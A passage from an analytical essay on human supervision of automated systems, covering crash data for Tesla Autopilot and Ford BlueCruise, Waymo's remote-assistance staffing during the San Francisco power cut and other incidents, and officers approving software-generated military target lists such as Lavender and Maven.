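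Simpler automation would probably have saved the woman in Tempe. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's equipment switched it off because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could receive conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre tested the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot. After the crash, Uber restored Volvo's system, removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in each car.

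### Tesla's Autopilot

Uber's operator had three weeks of training and a written ban on phones, while buyers of level 2 cars usually get only a manual. Tesla's level 2 system, Autopilot, keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the traffic ahead. Shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tried the system. In an email that Kahn and colleagues quote, he praised it and admitted to missing motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

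The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It excluded 377 in which another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These 211 crashes killed 14 people.

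For 109 of the frontal crashes, the reviewers could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In most of these crashes, the driver had at least as much time as an attentive driver would have had in Tempe. Yet among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked only in the last second. The review shows that lack of time was seldom the main problem when Autopilot drivers failed to deal with a hazard. It covered only crashes, so it cannot show how often they saw a hazard and dealt with it.

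In another 111 crashes, the drivers seem to have turned off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, without realising it, while the car went on controlling its speed. In 43 of the 55 cases that the reviewers studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds later. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then stopped steering, while the competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought that Tesla's design discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the car too much.

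In December 2023 Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot, a total of 2,031,220 according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The company acknowledged that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Its remedy, a software update, made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on the automatic steering, and eventually suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came with no training and that drivers could ignore some of its safety features.

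NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 but opened another into whether the recall had worked (The Washington Times, 2024). That November, Kahn and colleagues still considered the effect of the changes unclear.

### Full Self-Driving

Tesla also sells a more capable system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles traffic lights and junctions. It too is level 2, so the driver must watch the road despite the name.

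In October 2024 NHTSA began to examine how Tesla's "full self-driving" mode performs in fog, glare and other conditions that reduce visibility. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* (Marquette, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers more than three million cars and that NHTSA listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, the cameras were not picking out hazards and the software did not alert drivers quickly enough. Fog is especially dangerous for this kind of supervision because it hides the road from both the cameras and the driver, so a driver who relies on the alert gets it late, when they cannot see the road well either.

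NHTSA is also investigating whether Full Self-Driving breaks traffic laws. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla about the system's ability to detect and obey traffic signals, signs and lane markings. Supervising a car at a red light is harder than driving it, because the supervisor has to wait to see whether the car will brake. A car approaching a light at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) must start braking 37.5 metres before the line if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, still needs 16 metres.

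time to notice and correct = (37.5 m − 16 m) ÷ 15 m/s ≈ 1.4 seconds

A manual driver could have planned the stop from much further back. A cautious supervisor can gain time by braking whenever in doubt, but then the system is of little use.

### Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it drove into stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

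In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had changed lanes in time to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked back and forth between the screen and the road, spending four seconds in total on the screen and one on the road, and never looked at the road for more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

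In Philadelphia a week later, the Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The driver had been drinking and was probably looking at her phone. She hit one of two stopped cars that had been visible to her for about five seconds. A driver ahead of her had swerved around them but then lost control and hit the barriers, so the stopped cars were also a danger to people driving by hand.

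Neither Ford braked automatically. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control did not respond to any vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors could misidentify a sign or bridge as a stopped car, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. False alarms are a real problem, and NHTSA gathered about 25,900 reports of unexpected braking by Teslas. However, it counted no crashes among them and closed the case without requiring any action.

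The Mach-E's manual did not tell drivers about the 65 mph limit. A driver who had seen the car slow for stationary traffic in town could reasonably have expected it to do the same on a motorway. Emergency braking was a separate function with no such limit, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect that generation of sensors to recognise a stopped car at motorway speed in the dark.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that drivers carry legal and moral responsibility for systems they do not fully understand and cannot always correct. The undisclosed speed limit supports their argument, but it does not excuse looking at a phone, which the manual warned against. Both drivers would probably have seen the stopped cars if they had watched the road.

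The NTSB found that driver distraction and overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to both crashes, and that alcohol also contributed to the one in Philadelphia. It also concluded that an updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes, according to CBT News. NHTSA has opened its own inquiry, WardsAuto reports.

Better automatic braking might help more, and the driver would not need to be watching for it to work. From September 2029, most new US cars must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and must at least start braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph with automatic braking that meets this rule might hit a stopped vehicle at 39 mph. In one analysis of past crashes, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 per cent at 74 mph and under 1 per cent at 39 mph.

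### Takeover time and the slowest drivers

Takeover time, which is how long a driver needs to resume control after the car asks or fails, can be short. Nineteen minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Some minutes before the San Antonio crash, BlueCruise twice prompted the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds each time. Both people later failed to react to a hazard in time. Responding to an alert is easier than noticing, without one, that the car has missed something.

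How long a driver has looked away from the road also affects the response. William Horrey and Christopher Wickens tested this in a driving simulator, according to a summary by the NTSB. Occasionally, a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average, and none of them crashed. After looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often.

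These drivers were steering by hand, so they did not also have to take over from a machine. Even the slower average response time was within the 2.5 seconds available, so the average does not show the drivers who responded too late or had too little time left to brake, who matter most for safety.

The same problem applies to any takeover. As an example with invented figures, suppose two groups of drivers each receive 1,000 requests to take over, with five seconds to respond to each.

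| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover times | All 3 seconds | 950 of 2.5 seconds, 50 of 12.5 seconds |
| Average | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Too late | 0 | 50 |

If training made the quick responses in group B a second faster, the average would fall to about two seconds, but 50 responses would still come too late. To prevent those crashes, the designers would have to warn drivers earlier, get the slowest drivers to respond faster or have the car stop safely by itself. A level 3 car that gives everyone the average takeover time plus a small margin will not give the most distracted drivers enough time.

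The drivers in NHTSA's Autopilot crashes seem to come from this slow tail. Drivers who react within a couple of seconds to a hazard visible for ten rarely appear in crash files. In 19 of the crashes, the hazard was visible for at least ten seconds, and an average reaction time would hide the drivers involved.

### What driver monitoring changes

For years, most level 2 cars checked for attention by measuring whether the driver slightly turned the wheel, which is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. Mukherjee and colleagues describe 103 interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues in which Tesla users said the check was easy to get around. NHTSA found that drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged.

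Cameras track where a driver is looking, but engineers set the rules for whether the system treats the driver as attentive. Ford's system issued an alert when a driver looked away from the road for five seconds straight, but a 0.2-second glance back could restart the count. The San Antonio driver's quick glances kept resetting it, and the system classed him, with medium to high confidence, as attentive in the last five seconds.

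The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, sets stricter rules for its top ratings.

| | Ford's system in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after one long look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Alert after repeated short looks away | None | 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated looks |
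| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver spent 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds looking away from the road, so Euro NCAP's rule for repeated looks would have required a warning. But a warning might not have prevented the crash. Ford's system had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before it, and by the last five seconds he was looking mostly at the screen again. The alerts may have briefly brought his eyes back to the road, but he still had a reason to look away because he wanted directions to the charger.

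A camera also cannot tell whether someone has understood what is in front of them. In Philadelphia, Ford's system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. NTSB investigators put another person in the same position and found that the camera counted a look at a phone on top of the steering wheel as a look at the road. The system also could not detect that the driver had been drinking, because Ford had designed it to detect only distraction.

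Even a sober driver who is looking at the road may miss a rare hazard. In laboratory tests that NTSB cites, people who watched road scenes for less than half a second usually spotted a sudden hazard when half the scenes contained one, but missed 57 per cent of hazards when only one scene in a hundred did. A driver supervising a reliable car likewise rarely has a hazard to respond to. Driver monitoring can still make long periods of inattention less likely, but it has to counter the automation's tendency to encourage inattention. Several studies of ordinary driving found that people look away for longer and use devices more at level 2 than when they drive by hand.

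Monitoring is more effective when it changes what the car does. If the driver ignored repeated alerts, the Ford would slow almost to a stop or stop completely. Tesla's recall added a feature that suspends drivers from using Autosteer, its automatic steering, if they are repeatedly inattentive. Neither measure works if the system incorrectly detects where the driver is looking, or if the driver looks up just long enough to register as attentive.

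The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no such standard, although the NTSB has asked NHTSA to set one. American drivers therefore depend largely on what each company chooses to install. More than half of the 2023 models from nine large manufacturers selling in the United States could operate at level 2.

### Whether a supervised car is safer

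Manufacturers argue that a supervised system is safer than a person driving alone, because the system does not get tired or distracted and the driver can correct its mistakes. It can also help people who are in no state to drive. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a man who had a heart attack and relied on Full Self-Driving to take him 13 miles to hospital. A supervised system would be worth having if it prevented more crashes than its drivers' inattention caused, even if those drivers sometimes failed badly.

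Tesla has repeatedly told the public that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human driving. A letter to NHTSA from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), based on a Reuters investigation, calls the statistics behind this claim weak and misleading. The letter is a political document, but NHTSA had already found gaps in Tesla's data. Tesla mainly learned of crashes in which airbags or similar devices went off, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. Its cars also sometimes failed to report severe crashes, for example when the impact had broken the antenna.

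It is also hard to compare Tesla with its rivals. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 level 2 incidents to NHTSA, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learns of many crashes automatically from its cars, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum. Some of the difference must therefore come from how the companies find out about crashes.

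Even complete crash counts can mislead unless they compare driving on the same kind of road. Drivers often use these systems on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. In this invented example, the supervised system is 20 per cent worse than manual driving both on motorways and on other roads.

| | Manual driving | Supervised system |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million motorway miles | 1.0 | 1.2 |
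| Crashes per million city miles | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Share of miles on motorways | 30% | 90% |
| Crashes per million miles overall | 3.1 | 1.6 |

Overall, the worse system appears to halve the number of crashes. Similar errors arise if the system's users are older than other drivers, have newer cars or turn it off in bad weather. A company can also make its system look safer by counting a crash as manual when the driver took over a moment before impact. NHTSA avoids this by requiring reports of serious crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

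Critics' figures can have the same weakness. A study by the car website iSeeCars gave Tesla the highest fatal crash rate of any make in the United States, at 5.6 fatal crashes per billion miles. That rate includes miles people drove by hand, and it does not show whether Tesla drivers use different roads or drive faster than others.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, made a fairer comparison of Nissan and BMW models with level 2 systems against the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After adjusting for differences such as headlights and visibility, it found no lower crash rate in the level 2 cars and concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience, according to NTSB.

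The study's newest cars were 2019 models, with less capable systems than those on sale now. The study also compared total crashes, including those that happened when the system was off, which makes a benefit hard to detect. If people use a system for a tenth of their miles and it prevents a fifth of the crashes on those miles, total crashes fall by only about 2 per cent. The study therefore counts against claims that those older systems have a large benefit, but it cannot rule out a modest benefit or harm.

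The comparison is still the right one, because buyers can have emergency braking without a system they must supervise. An earlier study that Mukherjee and colleagues cite found that emergency braking with a collision warning cut rear-end crashes by about half. The person still drives the car, and emergency braking takes over only when the driver has failed to react.

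## Driverless cars and their remote staff

A driverless taxi carries nobody whose job is to watch the road. Its operator employs people in distant offices who respond to requests from the car but don't steer it continuously. The industry calls this remote assistance. Unlike the drivers in the previous section, who had one car to watch the whole time, a remote assistant starts watching a car only when it sends a request for help.

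Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was providing more than 400,000 rides a week by February 2026. Its cars operate at SAE level 4, which means they do all the driving within a limited area and must bring themselves to a safe stop if something fails. People are out of the loop for most of what the cars do, and are in the loop only for decisions where a car waits for their answer.

### How a car asks for help

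Much of what the public knows about this work comes from letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. The published file, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), begins with the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, and also contains Waymo's.

The car sends a question when its software encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, sometimes even if it could go ahead confidently. Waymo's system passes the question to an available agent whom the company has certified for that kind of question. The agent looks at the scene and answers, or suggests a path around the obstacle. The car compares the advice with what its own sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one Waymo video, the car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. The agent then returns to a shared pool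 and takes the next question, usually from a different car.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote help to phoning a friend. Waymo wrote to Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car settles the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the remote worker can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see what its software plans to do. But the worker has not followed the journey. A remote assistant has a few seconds to understand the situation, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process.

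Waymo's remote agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate its cars. The closest they come is a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. By February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Aurora and May Mobility do not let remote staff drive at all. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take direct control of a robotaxi that has nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph.

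### Why they do not steer in an emergency

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay between car and agent at about 150 milliseconds for its American offices and 250 milliseconds for its offices abroad, which are in the Philippines. For remote steering, the picture has to travel one way and the command the other, so the delay counts twice. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car covers this much extra ground:

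American office: 30 m/s × 0.3 s = 9 m

Philippine office: 30 m/s × 0.5 s = 15 m

The person adds more delay than the link does. In Horrey and Wickens's simulator, drivers who had barely looked away from the road still took 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard, enough time for the car to travel another 45 metres. A remote agent would first have to open the request and work out what the camera was showing. If that took five seconds, the car would travel 150 metres. Even with a perfect link, a remote agent could not practically rescue a car in an emergency, so the car must avoid collisions by itself. Waymo says in its letter that help requests are not meant for that purpose.

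Senator Edward J. Markey's office found in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the industry, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This is a reason to worry about Tesla's remote driving, although delay is less dangerous at 10 mph than at motorway speed. Delay is less of a concern for remote advice. If a stationary car needs advice on whether a lane is closed, half a second matters only if the scene changes in the meantime.

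### How many cars one person can help

Researchers who study people supervising several robots call the number that one person can handle the fan-out:

machines per person = 1 + (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes)

The 1 stands for the machine the person is helping, and the fraction is the number of other machines, which must operate without help until their turn. If a car can drive for ten minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, one person can look after 21 cars.

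In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Waymo has not published how often its cars request help, and Markey's office reports that all seven companies refused to disclose this. By the same formula, if each request takes 30 seconds, one agent can handle 43 cars only if the average car goes at least 21 minutes between requests.

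Treating the requests as a queue gives the same limit. Seventy people who each answer 120 requests an hour can handle 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car. Waymo says only that an interaction typically lasts "seconds", so the table shows results for three possible lengths.

| Time per request | Requests 70 agents can answer in an hour | Per car, for 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25,200 | 8.4 |
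| 30 seconds | 8,400 | 2.8 |
| 60 seconds | 4,200 | 1.4 |

At ten requests per car per hour, the agents would fall behind even if each request took only ten seconds. Their capacity is probably lower than the table suggests, because the 70 include the team that deals with collisions and the police, and agents can take only the kinds of request they are certified for. Demand is probably lower too, because some of the 3,000 cars are always parked or charging.

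A large pool of operators copes well with ordinary variation. In the opening section's example, a lone operator who was busy 90 per cent of the time kept vehicles waiting for 135 seconds on average. If 70 equally busy operators share one queue, the average wait is about one second, because somebody is nearly always about to finish. Response times therefore give little warning that a large pool is close to its limit. The calculation assumes that cars ask for help independently, but cars in the same city share weather, roadworks and an electricity supply.

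### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases the software also sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the reply.

Waymo (2026) gave the state's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, where they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself.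 Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, and the same cars must have stopped repeatedly. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in firefighters' way at two fires, one of them at the substation.

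The fan-out formula shows how a staffing level that normally works can fail in such conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each car meets a dark signal after two minutes of driving and needs a 30-second answer. One person can handle five cars instead of 43, so 70 people can handle 350. If all 829 cars were on the road at once, the agents could answer 140 requests a minute, so each car would get an answer about once every six minutes and stand still for about four of them.

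The workload was not extreme over the whole day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) counts more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed successfully. At 30 seconds each, confirming every one would have taken 58 hours, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes. Either the requests were bunched together, or the agents who could answer them were fewer or slower than this assumes. Waymo described a "concentrated spike", which supports the first explanation, but the second is hard to rule out because Waymo refused to tell the city its staffing ratio.

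None of this called for fast reactions. Waymo's managers had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge, and took almost another hour to suspend the service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That fits the timeline, but the engineers had also chosen what a car did while it waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the SAE standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. In his view, a car is properly at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a stop while it waits for help. A car that waits for help in the middle of a junction meets neither condition.

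Waymo responded by reducing how often its cars ask people for confirmation. Managers can now mark an area as blacked out, and cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told a city hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. More automation was probably right here, since the confirmation was an extra precaution from the early days of the service and the cars could already apply the rule for dark signals. Staff now make one decision about a whole district instead of separate decisions at hundreds of junctions, but somebody still has to make it in time.

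### A wrong answer about a school bus

Three weeks later, a remote agent answered an easier question incorrectly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, so traffic in both directions had to wait. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

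The car had stopped correctly before it requested help, and the human check led it to act illegally. Markey's office suggests that the agent may have lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images. Neither seems likely, because the Waymo agents without US licences work in the Philippines and a quarter-second delay would hardly hide a stationary bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

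The case also weakens the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore bad advice. To reject an answer, the software has to give its own evidence enough weight. Suppose that the car is 90 per cent sure that a bus is loading and that agents answer such questions wrongly one time in 20. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is still considerable:

(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

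If there is a one-in-three chance that the car would drive past children, it should stay where it is and send another request, since waiting takes only a little time. A simple rule could require a second agent to agree before the car passes anything that resembles a loading bus.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger vehicles with human drivers, and four of them passed before the Waymo did. But the school district had reported several earlier cases involving Waymo cars, and in December the company had issued a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The January incident happened after that recall, and an attentive agent could have prevented it by giving the right answer.

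### After a collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). In a recall the following month, Cruise acknowledged that its collision-detection software could make a car pull over when it should stay still. A California Assembly Transportation Committee analysis records that Cruise also lost its state permits to carry passengers and test without a driver.

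At 7 mph, a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, which is too little time for a remote worker to receive an alert, understand the picture and intervene. But the car had already stopped and did not have to move again right away. If Cruise had required a person's approval before a car moved after hitting someone, the worker could have taken as long as necessary to look. This is a rare case where requiring human approval would have had almost no downside, except when the stopped car itself was in danger from traffic.

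The NTSB reports that a Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica, California, braked before and after the impact and stopped in its lane. An agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The student had minor injuries. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, however, its cars pull over after detecting a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed it. That is safe only if the car can reliably detect whether anyone is trapped underneath.

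### Closed motorways

A remote assistant can help only if the car detects that it has a problem. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued testing there with trained staff behind the wheel. Waymo said the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

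The company had already tried to solve the problem in June, when it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because the software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A car that does not recognise a closure would not request help with it from remote agents, however many are available. This is the same kind of omission as the silent fire alarm in Kahn and colleagues' example. In a May incident, a passenger saw the signs, lights and police while the car sped up, but he was a customer with no role in supervising it.

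Constant remote watching would not be a good solution, because it would bring back the vigilance decrement and add the link delay. A more promising approach is to send the cars information that does not depend on their cameras, such as a live feed of closures from the road authorities, and to stop them from entering a road when the feed and the cameras disagree. This resembles Waymo's remedy for power cuts and has the same weakness, because it fails if someone forgets to record a closure or records it late.

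### Crash rates without a watching driver

Fortune reported in November that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the same percentage and adds a company figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

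Chance cannot explain a difference of that size over so many miles. Suppose, as an invented example, that human drivers had one injury crash per million miles. They would have had 270 over this distance, and Waymo would have had about 49. No driver sat in these cars to catch mistakes, so the result is much stronger evidence about how well the machine itself drives than Tesla's figures for supervised driving. It suggests that, on the roads where Waymo operates, a car can do better than the average driver without moment-to-moment supervision.

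It does not show that the remote staff are unnecessary, since they were helping throughout those miles, and it does not show how much they contribute. To measure that, Waymo would have to compare similar trips with and without remote help, or at least publish how often an agent's answer changed what the car did.

The choice of comparison also affects the result. Human averages include drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking, so a sober person in a new car with good emergency braking would be harder to beat. However, people do not report every minor crash to the police, while Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, so a comparison that did not correct for this would understate Waymo's advantage. Waymo chose the method and has a commercial interest in the result, but it lets NHTSA publish its crash narratives in full, which helps outsiders check its side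 of the comparison.

Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, or about three per 270 million. A fleet exactly that dangerous would still have one death or none over that distance about one time in six. An average over several years also mixes old software with new and city streets with motorways, so it is weak evidence of how the latest version handles a closed motorway at night.

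Most of the incidents in this section would not affect the 82 per cent figure, because the power cut, the school bus and the November closures involved no reported injury crash. A 40-minute ambulance delay may cause serious harm that never appears in a crash database. Waymo can therefore have a much better crash record than human drivers, and the DMV can still have good reason to restrict it. A software error that sends one car into a construction site can also send any other car in the fleet into the next closure, whereas a human driver's mistake involves only one car.

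### Rules on remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. The Department of Transportation's national strategy, published in September, promises future rules but creates no binding duties.

California has gone further. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April that set qualifications and training for remote staff and require companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. When officials close an area, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

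In September the governor signed another law, Senate Bill 1246, most of which applies from July 2028. It regulates where remote drivers work and what licences they hold, and requires local technicians who can go to a stranded car, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that companies will face penalties if their cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes.

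An early version of the bill required one remote worker for every three passenger cars, which legislators later loosened to one for every five, according to a California Legislature analysis. Legal 500's list of the main requirements in the signed law includes no ratio. According to a digest published by CalMatters, the bill instead requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that might run at once, which guarantees a connection but does not ensure that a worker is available to answer.

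The free-market Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars ask for help. The fan-out formula supports this objection. One worker for every five cars would have meant 600 people on duty for Waymo's 3,000 cars instead of 70. If each car made a 30-second request every 20 minutes, each worker would be busy about an eighth of the time. But the invented power-cut example also allowed five cars per person, so a ratio that looks excessive on an ordinary day may be barely enough in an emergency. A limit on how long a car may wait for an answer would deal with both situations. A company could meet it by adding staff, using cars that ask fewer questions, or taking cars off the road before the queue grows. To enforce it, regulators would need each company's records of how long its cars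 waited, including the longest waits as well as the average.

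## Target lists produced by software and approved by officers

An officer who approves an air strike from a list usually sees only a file about the target, parts of which may be years old, whereas Waymo's remote agents can look at the street before they answer a car's question. Armed forces produce such lists with decision support systems, in which software finds, ranks or recommends targets and a person approves them. According to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli system Lavender rated people in Gaza as suspected militants. US Central Command used another system, the Maven Smart System, to plan its strikes on Iran in 2026.

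### From raw data to a ranked list

The software's inputs include satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted calls, phone locations, informants' reports and existing database entries. The software links each item to a place or a person, so a photograph, a radio signal and an old report can all appear under the same building. It then labels the building, for example as a "command post", or scores the person, and ranks the possible targets by how well they fit the commander's aims. Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and check whether the strike would be legal before a commander approves it.

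Palantir's Maven software combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally each had a part in the "kill chain", the US military's term for the sequence from intelligence to launch. Maven now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews, so an error in the original data passes through Maven and reaches reviewers as part of a finished file.

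The software can also make errors. In February 2024 Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported on American soldiers who used Maven to find objects in imagery. The soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are nearly three years old and are weak evidence of the current version's accuracy. Even perfect tank recognition wouldn't correct a database entry that gives the wrong use for a building.

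### Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call in April 2024. The officers, who had all served during the war in Gaza, said that Lavender gave almost everyone in the territory a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

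One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked people who had acquired a militant's old phone, shared a militant's name, or worked for the police or civil defence. Checking the target's sex could catch these mistakes only when the person was a woman.

According to Abraham's sources, the army began to rely on the lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If the same error rate applied to the full list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The number could be higher. One source said officers accepted lower scores on days when they were short of targets, and the accuracy found at one cut-off score may not hold at a lower one.

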